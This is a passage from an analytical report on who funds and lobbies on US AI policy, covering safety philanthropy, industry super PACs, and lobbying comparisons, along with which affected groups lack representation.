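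The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. A panel of evaluators scores the applications, software combines the scores, and Tallinn makes the final adjustments. The rounds listed in its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* total about $42 million for 2023 and $24 million for 2024. The 2025 round came to $35 million, so the fund has not grown as Coefficient Giving has. A smaller fund, described in Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, offered about $10 million in 2026 for work on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe.

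The Future of Life Institute makes grants and lobbies. Bello, who leads its multilateral work, writes in *Recommendations for the AI Impact Summit* (2026) that it funds research and advises governments on regulation. Its wealth comes largely from cryptocurrency that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, gave it in 2021. The gift was then valued at about $660 million, though a large holding of a volatile coin rarely sells for its quoted price.

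Employees of AI companies are the hardest donors to count. Six Anthropic employees appear in election filings because they gave to super PACs, but they could put far more into donor-advised funds without the public knowing. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith that spending a tenth of that each year would come to roughly $40 billion, still under 10 percent of American giving.

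Little is known about what employees of these companies plan to give, and AI policy is only one of the causes they may support. Fortune (2026) reported that one campaign for farmed animals, whose promoters also held dinners at AI companies, had raised $2.3 million. Berger said his organization had "basically no idea" how much it would receive, because Anthropic's donors are a collection of individuals.

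### One grant list, three totals

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 list is unusually useful because it gives nearly every grant and its amount. The fund recommended $34.33 million for 88 projects. How much of that was for AI policy depends on what counts as policy work. The table sorts recipients by their main activity because the list gives little detail beyond "general support".

| Definition | Recipients it adds | Adds | Running total | Share of all grants |
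|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocacy for particular laws | AI Policy Institute, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode AI, Secure AI Project | $3.3 million | $3.3 million | 10% |
| Plus policy research | RAND's technology and security center, Foundation for American Innovation, Centre for the Governance of AI and ten other centers | $6.8 million | $10.1 million | 29% |
| Plus informing the public and officials | AI Futures Project, Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Palisade Research, Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, CivAI, Center for Humane Technology, AI Lab Watch | $7.0 million | $17.1 million | 50% |

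The broad total is five times the narrow one, mostly because it includes organizations that combine policy with other work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), for example, began as a mathematics research group and now campaigns for an international halt to the most advanced AI development. Only part of its $1.6 million is policy funding, so counting all or none of it misstates the policy share. The rest of the list is mainly technical research, training and biosecurity.

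The narrow definition is best for comparing grants with lobbying reports, since it covers groups that ask legislators for something specific. The broad one is closer to what the grants might accomplish, because reading a scenario about runaway AI can influence a senator more than meeting a lobbyist. Neither definition handles some technical work well. In 2024 the fund spent $4.1 million on engineering work intended for governance, developing "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", mechanisms built into chips that could enforce limits on their use.

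The award amounts also differ from what the recipients got. The Secure AI Project had already received a $520,000 advance, more than its final award of $383,000. About $1.4 million of MIRI's award was a matching pledge, which pays out only if other donors give too.

### Foundations concerned with rights, work and culture

Civil society has different funders, including the ten foundations that launched Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million initiative, in late 2025. The members are Ford, MacArthur, Omidyar Network, Mozilla, Mellon, Packard, Doris Duke, Lumina, Kapor and Siegel. The MacArthur Foundation announced the total without breaking it down by member.

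Most of that money will probably never fund work on legislation. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy, members have to make grants in only one of five areas, which include education and the protection of artists, so a foundation could meet its obligation by paying for AI lessons in schools.

The pooled fund, which Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages, gives a better idea of the policy share. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists ten grants of $500,000 each and $3 million for a project on how communities can influence AI. The AI Now Institute's grant is for policy research, the Center for Democracy and Technology's includes legislative and regulatory work, and the Council on Foreign Relations' is for policy analysis. Those three grants total $1.5 million of the $8 million listed. Including TechEquity, the Center on Resilience & Digital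 Justice and the Partnership on AI, which work on holding companies to account or on shared standards, would double the policy total to $3 million.

Humanity AI (2026) put the other $10 million into an open call for community-led projects on education, work and culture, which it launched in September. Some winners may press for local or state rules, but the fund emphasizes communities deciding how they use AI.

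### Industry money in nonprofits and think tanks

The OpenAI Foundation has far more money than any of these initiatives has announced. *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (Beaty, 2026) reported that the foundation promised to give away $1 billion within a year. Its programs cover disease research, jobs, communities and what it calls AI resilience, which deals with the new problems that more capable systems create. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs the resilience program, according to Fortune.

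Community groups have received much of the money the OpenAI Foundation has itemized so far. The foundation announced $40.5 million for them in December 2025 and another $50 million for 163 nonprofits in October 2026, according to its *Supporting Communities* (2026). The second round went to social services, arts organizations and local media, and the rules in the foundation's *Committing to communities* exclude think tanks and academic centers. Little of this is policy money under any of the definitions above. The grants are unrestricted and average $300,000, so a skeptic might still worry that a food bank that received one would hesitate to testify against the foundation's sister company. Recipients are free to use any AI product or none, but no rule could remove that worry.

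OpenAI the company also funds policy research directly, but on a much smaller scale. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) lists 14 projects that share $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits for OpenAI's models. The recipients include the right-leaning American Enterprise Institute, the centrist Democratic Progressive Policy Institute, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The grants average about $71,000 in cash, too little to make any of the large institutions dependent on OpenAI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended almost eleven times as much for the Foundation for American Innovation alone.

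The choice of topics may matter more than the size of the grants. None of the 14 project summaries mentions preemption or developers' legal liability, the subjects on which OpenAI has lobbied hardest against its critics. OpenAI did invite researchers to challenge its ideas, and one project will explain how to recognize and respond to uncontrolled self-improvement in AI systems. Two other projects cover matters that affect OpenAI's costs. The Tax Foundation will assess ways to tax an economy that uses more AI, and the Abundance Institute will write a framework for states that need more power for data centers.

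The public can examine these grants only because OpenAI announced them. If a company gave the same think tank $5 million without announcing it, the gift would generally not appear in any public return unless it went through a corporate foundation. The lack of a large reported total for industry funding of think tanks is therefore not evidence that the actual total is small.

### What a grant buys

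Lobbying reports cover contacts with officials and the work that supports those contacts, but grants mostly pay for earlier work. For example, the Progressive Policy Institute will use its OpenAI grant to design a system of portable worker benefits and identify the changes in law it would need. If a senator later introduces those changes as a bill, lobbying reports won't include the institute's drafting, provided it did the work for publication and not to support a lobbying contact. Safety and civil-rights groups also produce model bills and expert testimony this way.

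Grants can also put people inside government. The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains specialists in AI and biotechnology and helps them find one- or two-year placements in Senate offices, congressional committees, federal departments and think tanks such as RAND, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy gave it $2.9 million to start, the Washington Examiner reported in *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. At a hypothetical cost of $150,000 a year per fellow, the grant would pay for about 19 years of one fellow's work.

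The work of grant-funded fellows in Congress does not count as lobbying. A fellow in a senator's office works for the senator, so when she recommends an amendment, she is giving internal advice. Scientific societies have paid for congressional fellows since 1973, and legislators accept them because their offices have small budgets and few technical staff.

Funders on all sides also pay for journalism. The Tarbell Center, which trains reporters to cover AI and publishes the newsletter *Transformer*, received $783,000 in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round. Humanity AI gave the Pulitzer Center $500,000 for the same kind of training, and the OpenAI Foundation's community fund supports local newsrooms. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a Silicon Valley nonprofit close to the safety movement planned to spend that amount on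 AI coverage.

### The dispute over a few donors

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023), summarizing the investigation for Fortune, described an organization tied to OpenAI and Anthropic that was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". Critics feared that fellows who shared the funder's worldview would focus officials on speculative catastrophes rather than present harms such as discrimination, and perhaps steer them toward rules that suited the largest laboratories.

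Later critics, mostly from the right, make nearly the opposite complaint, that the same donors obstruct the industry. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, treats the donors' network as an extension of Anthropic. The Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, calls it a partisan machine.

Some criticism of the funders is well founded. Moskovitz, Tallinn and the foundation now called Macroscopic Ventures, a partner in the Astralis call, all invested in Anthropic in 2021. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. The network is also small. Caleb Watney, who directs Coefficient Giving's grants on U.S. AI policy, previously ran a think tank that Coefficient Giving had funded early on, according to its *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy,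 Caleb Watney* (2026). Two of the six main-track evaluators in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round were leaders of MIRI, a grantee, although nearly all of MIRI's award came from a different track.

Coefficient Giving says in a recruitment advertisement that its policy grantmakers can seed organizations "that wouldn't otherwise exist", so the number of AI safety groups in Washington is a poor measure of public concern.

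Other parts of the case are weak. Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine* reaches its total by adding $5.9 billion already spent to $37.8 billion in public pledges. Its $3.9 billion figure for Moskovitz's grants covers all causes, including malaria and farm animals, while Coefficient Giving committed $519 million to AI in 2024 and 2025 combined. The report also groups safety donors with Reid Hoffman, who co-founded an AI company. Its claim that Moskovitz gave $135 million to Democrats and nothing to Republicans is more relevant, because it undercuts his foundation's hope of building cross-party coalitions. However, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $777,000 for the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, is evidence that safety donors also fund groups on the right.

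Criticism of donor-funded media often relies on guilt by association. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* notes that the magazine The Argument received $1 million from Open Philanthropy and then published articles critical of AI companies. The grant was for coverage of economic growth, and nobody has shown that it influenced the articles. Readers still have reason to want such grants disclosed, and the same applies to *Transformer*, whose reporting on the industry's super PAC had consequences.

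Berger rejected the charge about Anthropic: "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." He said Coefficient Giving lacks the personal stakes of the two companies' leaders and shares notes with the OpenAI Foundation, which hired away one of his colleagues. Moskovitz and Tuna signed the Giving Pledge, a promise to give away most of their wealth, so a gain on Anthropic shares would probably increase their grant budget more than their fortune. This is better evidence against greed than against bias. Smith also calls Coefficient Giving a favorite of Anthropic executives and expects much of the new wealth to pass through it, so its independence will be harder to demonstrate as that money arrives.

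Berger argues more broadly that philanthropy should support causes with a strong ethical argument that might never win a majority. This defense fits his grants for shrimp welfare better than grants for AI policy, because a majority of American adults already want more control over how AI is used in their lives, according to a Pew Research Center survey that the Ford Foundation cites. A better defense of AI policy grants is that they pay to represent a large group that cannot easily organize itself, though concerns about catastrophe have had richer funders than concerns about wages.

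The fellows' effect on policy is still unknown. Legislators choose their fellows and can ignore them. The *Washington Examiner* notes that effective altruists (the movement from which Coefficient Giving grew) want roughly the same chip export controls as national security hawks, so a strict rule could be due to the hawks. Testing the fellows' effect would require comparing similar offices with and without fellows, before and after the fellows arrived. Critics have instead shown that the fellows had access, which is necessary for influence but easier to buy.

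### What dependence on a patron costs

A charity that depends on one large donor can lose its status as a public charity. To keep that status, a group generally needs a third of its support over five years to come from the public, and gifts from one person or private foundation count only up to 2 percent of the total. Suppose a group raises $10 million over that period, with $9 million from one foundation and $1 million from many small donors. Its public support is $1.2 million, or 12 percent. The group must then pass a looser test or become a private foundation, which would make lobbying prohibitively expensive. Money from a donor-advised fund generally counts in full, so a large donor can avoid the problem by giving through one, but the public then can't see who the donor is.

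Dependence on grants also limits what a group can safely say, because even without a threat from a funder, the group can know which positions might put a renewal at risk. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, has complained that effective altruist institutions avoid funding public pause campaigns because such campaigns could reduce the institutions' influence. The award to MIRI is a partial counterexample, but most of it depended on MIRI finding other donors.

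Funders have tried to reduce grantees' dependence on a few large donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund made $9.7 million of its 2025 awards as matching pledges, partly to make recipients more independent. Coefficient Giving raised more than $200 million in 2025 from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, more than double the previous year's total, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. Coefficient Giving's grants totaled more than $1 billion, so the couple still supplied roughly four-fifths of the money.

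The new donors would create a different dependence, on the value of AI companies, because much of their wealth is stock in those companies. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of the industry is coming to depend on the industry's valuations. If those valuations fell, the budgets of both the companies and their critics would shrink. Coefficient Giving is already helping its grantees grow, partly to prepare them for the money it expects. If that money comes late or goes to other causes, those groups will have larger payrolls and still rely on the same couple for most of their funding.

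## Comparing the sides on one scale

An election filing covers a single purchase, a lobbying report covers a quarter, and a grant announcement may cover three years. The figures need several corrections before anyone can add them up, and some of the corrections change which side appears to have spent more. By any method of counting, AI companies spend much more on federal lobbying than the groups that want stricter rules. The two sides spent almost the same amount on the 2026 congressional races. Which side spent more in total depends mostly on how much of the big companies' lobbying concerns AI and on which side Anthropic's money is counted.

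### Money raised, and money counted twice

Fundraising totals are the largest figures but the poorest measure of effort. In June 2026, Tech Oversight's *Election 2026* (2026) reported that 17 committees had raised more than $237 million and spent about $54 million. Meta alone had put $65 million into two committees that were still dormant that month, while its active committees had spent $1.9 million, according to an unsigned tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*. Publicized sums can be even further from actual spending. Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* found no record that Innovation Council Action, the nonprofit behind that push, had spent anything on federal elections.

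Transfers within a network also inflate the totals. Leading the Future raised $75.1 million, and its Democratic arm, Think Big, reported receiving $25.0 million. But Transformer's *Think Big* reports that $24.5 million of Think Big's money came from Leading the Future, so adding the two totals would count that money twice. Citation Needed removes most such transfers but still lists $5.5 million as Think Big's own, while Transformer finds only about $500,000 from outside the network. Citation Needed's total of $80.8 million for the network therefore probably includes a $5 million internal transfer. Donors gave about $75.9 million, 99 percent of it from Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and the Brockmans.

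Public First's three super PACs reported receiving $34.1 million by the end of September, but about $4.4 million of that was transferred from one of them to another. Of the remaining $29.7 million, $24.3 million came from the nonprofit Public First Action, according to Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC*, Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* and Citation Needed. The nonprofit had already announced that money as part of the $100 million it raised. The whole network therefore took in about $105 million, not the $134 million found by adding the nonprofit's total to the super PACs' total.

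Transformer's pages also show more spending than Citation Needed's October count, $26.4 million compared with $23.3 million. More than half of the gap is in the Bores primary, where Transformer lists $15.0 million, the same figure Stan reported, and Citation Needed lists $13.2 million. The trackers use the same FEC filings, so they probably treat amended or repeated reports differently. The smaller safety committees spent about another $10 million, which brings that side to roughly $37 million on congressional races. Leading the Future spent $37.6 million.

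### Lobbying, issue campaigns and grants

The seven companies with published lobbying totals (Meta, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI) spent $82 million on lobbying across all issues in 2025. The investigative news site Sludge (2026) puts the total for a wider list of 11 technology companies at more than $105 million. The roundups for 2026 are missing one quarter each for Amazon and Nvidia. If each spent the same in the missing quarter as in the known one, the seven spent $44.6 million in the first half of the year, or an estimated $89 million for the whole year if that pace holds.

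The calculations below estimate spending on AI lobbying by counting all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's lobbying and a quarter of the other five companies'. The quarter is a guess. For Meta, the true share could be anywhere from nearly zero to about 60 percent. Using this estimate reduces the two-year total from $171 million to $56 million.

Nobody has published a dollar total for lobbying by safety advocacy and civil society groups. The calculations use $10 million a year for both together, which is another guess. That is about three times what Anthropic spent on lobbying in 2025.

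The nonprofits that run issue campaigns publish even less, so they can only be compared by money raised. Public First Action kept about $76 million after its transfers to super PACs, including Anthropic's $40 million. Leading the Future's network said in April that it had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Subtracting the $75.9 million that reached its super PACs and the $25 million that Greg Brockman later withdrew leaves about $39 million, most of it presumably for Build American AI. If the network's total did not include that $25 million, which was Brockman's second gift, the remainder would be $64 million.

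Older figures suggest that such a pool exists. At the end of 2025, according to the news outlet NOTUS, the network had $70 million in cash, of which the lead super PAC held $39.3 million. That super PAC had sent its two affiliates $10 million two weeks earlier, so the nonprofit probably held about $20 million.

Most grant money funds technical research, so the table below includes only grants for advocacy and policy research. It assumes $30 million a year from Coefficient Giving, which expected to spend "tens of millions" annually, and includes $10 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Recipients spend some of this money on lobbying, so it overlaps slightly with the $10 million a year assumed for lobbying.

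| Millions of dollars | Year | Industry | Safety advocacy | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal lobbying, all issues | 2025 | 82 | No published total | No published total |
| Federal lobbying, all issues | 2026, estimated | 89 | No published total | No published total |
| Congressional races | 2026 | 38 | 37 | None identified |
| State races | 2026, to August | About 20 | No published total | No published total |
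| Nonprofit issue campaigns, money raised | 2025–2026 | About 39 | About 76 | No published total |
| Policy grants | 2025 | None itemized | 10, from one fund | None itemized |
| Policy grants | 2026 | 1 | About 30, expected | Up to 3 |

A small part of the money for congressional races was spent in late 2025. The state figure is an estimate by the Tech Oversight Project, and most of that money came from Meta and Google.

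### How the ratio moves

The next table shows how many dollars industry spent for each dollar from safety advocacy and civil society together over the two years.

| What counts | All company lobbying | AI share of lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying and elections | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| The same, plus issue campaigns, with Anthropic's gifts as safety money | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| The same, with Anthropic's gifts as industry money | 3.3 | 2.1 |
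| Anthropic's gifts and its lobbying both as safety money | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Anthropic's gifts as safety money, plus policy grants | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Anthropic's gifts as safety money, plus every AI safety grant | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Congressional races only | 1.0 | 1.0 |

For example, the ratio of 4.0 comes from dividing one side's $228.6 million ($171 million of lobbying, $37.6 million for congressional races and $20 million for state races) by the other side's $57 million ($20 million of assumed lobbying and $37 million for races).

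Industry leads in lobbying in every version of the comparison. Even if only a quarter of the big companies' lobbying concerns AI, the other side would have to spend $28 million a year to match it, and no union or advocacy group had more than about 29 lobbyists on AI in 2025. Spending on congressional races is roughly tied whichever tracker's numbers are used, but the tie depends on how the money is sorted into sides. Counting the Public First network as industry money would put industry ahead by about six to one, while moving only the Anthropic employees' gifts to the industry side would put it ahead by 1.2 to one.

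It is less certain that industry outspends everyone else overall. With issue campaigns included, industry falls behind if AI makes up less than 12 percent of the five big companies' lobbying. With policy grants also included, it falls behind if that share is under 40 percent. Which side Anthropic's $40 million is counted on matters nearly as much as this guess about lobbying. Switching it roughly doubles the ratio in the AI-share version, from 1.1 to 2.1.

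Including every safety grant reverses the result, since Coefficient Giving's AI commitments alone should exceed $1.3 billion over the two years. But that counts grants to alignment laboratories as lobbying. By the same logic, the industry column should include the companies' own research budgets, which would be far larger than everything else in the table.

Other choices would have the opposite effect. Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, spent $446 million on the midterms, according to *Elon Blew Half a Billion Dollars on Nothing* (Steinhorn, 2026). Counting all of it as AI money would raise the second row's 2.0 to 5.4, but that would be hard to defend because Musk also has a car company, a rocket company and a long list of political causes. There is a stronger case for counting the Brockmans' $25 million gift to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump. Bloomberg Government reports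 it alongside their equal gift to Leading the Future, and the couple, whose fortune is in OpenAI, may well have had AI policy in mind. The table leaves it out because MAGA Inc. has no stated AI purpose.

The gap seems to have narrowed. For lobbying and elections alone, the ratio of industry to safety spending falls from about 8 to 1 in 2025 to about 3 to 1 in 2026, or from 2.5 to 1 down to 1.9 to 1 if only the AI share counts. Safety donors had barely begun to spend on elections in 2025. Under Tullock's formula, a ratio of 2 to 1 would give industry a two-in-three chance of winning, but only if both sides' dollars were equally effective and all the money went to the same fight.

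### Comparisons that others have published

The most-used lobbying comparison is by Tanglis and O'Grady, writing for Public Citizen. They count 5,016 corporate lobbyist–client pairs in 2025 and 1,094 for everyone else, or 4.6 to 1. They treat any business as corporate, including hospitals, drugmakers and News Corp, and some of these businesses are fighting AI developers over copyright. Software and services companies had 1,448 pairs, or only 1.3 for each non-corporate pair. Adding media and entertainment, where Public Citizen puts Meta and Google, raises the ratio to 1.7 but still leaves out Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz. The ratio for the AI industry itself must therefore lie between 1.7 and 4.6. The non-corporate count also includes universities, which may want only research money from Congress.

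Public Citizen's second comparison covers elections. Its report *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* (2026) attributes $60 million to Big Tech and AI through March 2026, including $50 million for Leading the Future. By then the committee had received $75 million from its four main donors. The $25 million difference matches the Brockmans' gifts, so Public Citizen presumably counted theirs as personal money. A tally of corporate money also leaves out the individuals who fund safety advocacy, which suits an organization that campaigns against corporate influence.

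Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, tracks only one side. Its website, AI Money Watch, follows the committee Leading the Future, Common Dreams reported. Voters can use the site to see whom the committee supports, but they won't learn from it that a rival network spent $26 million.

Transformer tracks both networks and labels them "pro-safety" and "pro-innovation". Safety donors help fund Transformer, but its figures come directly from the FEC. Its main technical weakness is in matching donors to companies, which it does by the employer a donor reports (Transformer, *About This Tracker*). Greg Brockman's $12.5 million appears under OpenAI, but Anna Brockman's does not, because her entry names no employer.

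White dislikes both networks and treats both as AI industry money. Her $79 million is therefore a good total for the election, but it overstates spending by the industry's side, since nearly half came from committees that want stricter rules. Anthropic has an obvious interest in how lopsided the money looks. When it announced its first gift to Public First Action, it argued that "vast resources have flowed to political organizations" opposed to regulation, according to WYSU. That was true of the election money in February 2026, but by November the two sides had spent about the same amount.

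### What the dollars leave out

Some of the industry's advantages cost it almost nothing, such as knowing more about its systems than anyone else does. According to Sludge, academics told the Associated Press that lobbyists who present their meetings as education gain an edge over impartial policy groups. Ian Kalin, whose defense company TurbineOne pays for lobbyists, told Bloomberg Government that they "can be worth the investment" because officials, like the public, struggle to tell AI products apart.

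An outside researcher who wants to study a frontier model usually needs the developer's permission and often its credits to pay for computing power. OpenAI's policy grants included as much in credits for its models as in cash. Those credits cost OpenAI less than their list price, and they steer researchers toward its products.

Data-center companies can promise a particular district jobs, construction contracts and tax revenue, and no form records these promises as political spending. The AI Infrastructure Coalition, founded in November 2025, includes Meta, Microsoft, Google, ExxonMobil and Duke Energy and is led by a former senator and a former House member. When Tanglis and O'Grady wrote about it in early 2026, it had not yet appeared in any lobbying report. Three former members of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission also work for or advise firms connected to the data center industry,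 and no filing puts a dollar value on their knowledge of the agency.

Access to officials depends only partly on money. Andreessen advises Trump, whose guests at a White House dinner in September 2025 included executives from OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta. Small donations may help donors keep their access to members of Congress. Citation Needed's *Elections* lists 20 candidates who received a total of about $2.0 million directly from AI companies' donors in races without AI super PACs. House Speaker Mike Johnson received $109,000 and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, received $104,000. Both held safe seats and hardly needed the money to win.

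The other side has free resources too. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, all signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A safety group can quote these industry leaders to a senator, which may be more persuasive than anything it could buy. Unions can also supply many volunteers to knock on doors or fill a zoning hearing, and federal spending totals don't count them.

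Public opinion may be the largest resource that a comparison of spending leaves out. In a 2025 Pew survey cited by Bloomberg Government, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". Chow (2026) argues in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centers helped Democrats win while well-funded committees struggled to turn money into victories. The national swing toward Democrats makes that hard to prove, but the 40 local votes against data centers were on the issue itself, and comparing super PAC budgets would not have predicted them.

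## Who takes part and who is missing

Spending totals can show that one side had less money, but they leave out groups that spend nothing. Members of those groups may be losing because nobody represents them. An organization with a small budget still appears in lobbying reports, hearing transcripts and dockets (an agency's public files on a proposed rule or a request for advice). People without an organization rarely appear in these records, so the only way to find them is to compare who took part with who has something at stake.

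### Who turns up

*The Unheavenly Chorus* (2012), by the political scientists Kay Schlozman, Sidney Verba and Henry Brady, is the best-known count of who takes part in Washington politics across all subjects. It classified the organizations in a directory of Washington lobbying at four points between 1981 and 2006. Roughly half were companies or business associations, about 1 percent were unions, and less than 1 percent were groups for the poor. Professionals had plenty of associations, while workers in low-skilled jobs had hardly any representation apart from unions.

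AI lobbying looks even more lopsided. Business accounted for 82 percent of the lobbyist–client pairs that Public Citizen counted for 2025. Because a big company hires many lobbyists, it has more weight in that count than in a count of organizations.

A seat at a congressional hearing costs almost nothing, but a committee has to offer it. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Her table sorts the 21 witnesses by the interest they belonged to. Eight worked for technology companies, including the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic. She links five more to the industry, past or present, among them a former OpenAI employee and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The rest were four academics, three representatives of news and broadcasting companies, and New Hampshire's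 secretary of state. Nobody came from a union, a parents' group or a consumer organization. (Her text gives industry "ten of sixteen participants", which does not match her own table.)

Leach also grouped the testimony into themes and found three claims that industry witnesses made and senators echoed: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies have to lead it. Her evidence that the senators got these ideas from the companies is thin. For the claim that nobody can stop AI, she quotes an Nvidia executive and Senator Cory Booker, who both compared AI to a genie out of its bottle. But Booker made the comparison first, at the first hearing, and the executive made it at the third.

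One subcommittee is also a small sample. In September 2023, the Senate's leaders invited the president of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, to a private forum on AI with heads of technology companies. Not every industry witness opposed regulation. Sam Altman proposed a federal agency to license powerful models at the first of Leach's hearings.

Anyone can comment on a federal docket, so dockets are a better test of who wants to be heard. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 13,698 comments on 40 AI dockets from 10 agencies. They kept the 2,664 that seemed substantive and used language models to extract every source the commenters cited. Businesses were the largest group, with 709 comments, but a business comment of typical length cited about four sources, compared with about nine for a civil society organization. Universities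 cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations cited about 1.7 times as many sources as individual companies, including far more legal and government documents, perhaps because companies and their associations divide the work.

Tran and colleagues tested for "information capture", in which companies overwhelm a regulator with technical material that nobody else can match. They found little evidence that comments alone cause it. This finding is limited because a company's main advantage is what it knows about its own systems, which it can assert without citing anything. The researchers also could not measure whether the comments changed any rule, since many of the dockets have not led to one.

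The study excluded 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, and individuals had written at least 8,327 of those. That is 61 percent of everything the agencies received. Leaving these out makes sense in a study of citations, but it means that most of the people who took part do not appear in the results. Many had written only a paragraph or signed a form letter, which fits Olson's view that people will do something for a cause if it requires almost nothing of them.

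*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Kevin Wei and three colleagues, draws on interviews with 17 AI policy experts about how companies influence policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems officials discuss, and 13 mentioned advocacy, which includes lobbying. Ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control of information. No disclosure form covers agenda-setting, the channel they mentioned most often. These counts do not measure how strong each channel is, and experts who worry about regulatory capture may be more likely to agree to an interview about it.

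### Who speaks for whom

**Workers outside unions** have their jobs and wages at stake. The share of American workers who worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete rose seven points in a year to 27 percent, according to the Gallup poll in Saad (2026), *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*. Only about one in ten American employees belongs to a union. Unions lobby for laws that would cover everyone, but their strongest tool is the contract, which protects only the workers it covers. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America struck for almost five months and won limits on how studios may use AI in scripts. A freelance translator or a call-center worker without a union has no employer-wide contract to strike over. These workers are the clearest case of a large group with no organization of its own, and the unions that sometimes speak for them have to answer to their members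 first.

**Users.** Each chatbot user has a little at stake, such as privacy, price or harm from a wrong answer. No association of AI users has any weight in Washington. Consumer Reports, EPIC and Public Citizen speak for users, with a few lobbyists and policy staff funded by grants or members, but they are outspent. Consumer Reports is an example of Olson's selective incentives, because many of its members pay to read product ratings, which lets it spend part of its income on advocacy. AI companies also claim to speak for users when they warn that rules would take useful products away. Heavy users do not seem to agree, since 73 percent of daily AI users said in a University of Southern California survey that government does too little to regulate AI.

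**Parents.** A parent whose child is in danger has far more at stake than an ordinary user, and some of these parents have organized. In September 2025, parents of teenagers who had died by suicide after long exchanges with chatbots testified before a Senate subcommittee. Their testimony cost very little and drew more attention than most lobbying campaigns do, as Wilson's account of scandal and entrepreneurs would suggest. But parents have no agreed representative. Common Sense Media, the best-known group, backed a ballot measure with OpenAI that other child-safety advocates thought was too weak. If a company can choose which of a group's representatives to work with, the group can lose influence without being outspent.

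**Creators.** Writers, artists and musicians want to control the use of their work in AI training or be paid for it. The industries that own much of that work are well organized. At the Senate hearing on journalism, three of Leach's four witnesses represented media companies or their trade associations. Record companies, publishers and songwriters' societies also pay lobbyists. But a magazine publisher that licenses its archive may keep the money, so its interests differ from a freelancer's.

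Individual artists have relied on cheaper methods. The near-duplicate comments that Tran and colleagues removed included a form letter about copyright, which one person signed as a skilled artist in animation and another as the owner of a small animation business. Creators have also used class actions, in which a few plaintiffs and their lawyers can sue for everyone in the same position. The lawyers take their fee from the settlement, so nobody has to collect dues. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, to settle such a suit over pirated books. Class actions work only where the law already gives people a right they can sue over.

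**Small businesses.** Most small companies will buy AI rather than build it. They want low prices, a choice of suppliers and somebody to hold responsible when a product fails. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which had more lobbyists on AI than any other organization in 2025, represents business in general, and its members include companies that would be held responsible. Large companies also speak for small ones. At the Senate hearings, Altman urged that no new law should stop innovation by "smaller companies", an argument that helps developers of every size. Small businesses are well represented on taxes and labor law, but it's hard to find an organization whose main concern on AI is the small company as a customer.

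**People abroad.** American rules on chips and models affect people in every country. Foreign citizens cannot vote in American elections or legally fund campaigns, so they depend on their own governments, which may drop an objection to an export rule in return for a trade deal. The richest foreign companies can hire their own lobbyists. Leach cites reporting that companies build data centers in Latin America partly because environmental rules are weaker there, even in regions at high risk of drought. People living near the data centers can protest at home, but they have no representative in the country where the companies make their main decisions.

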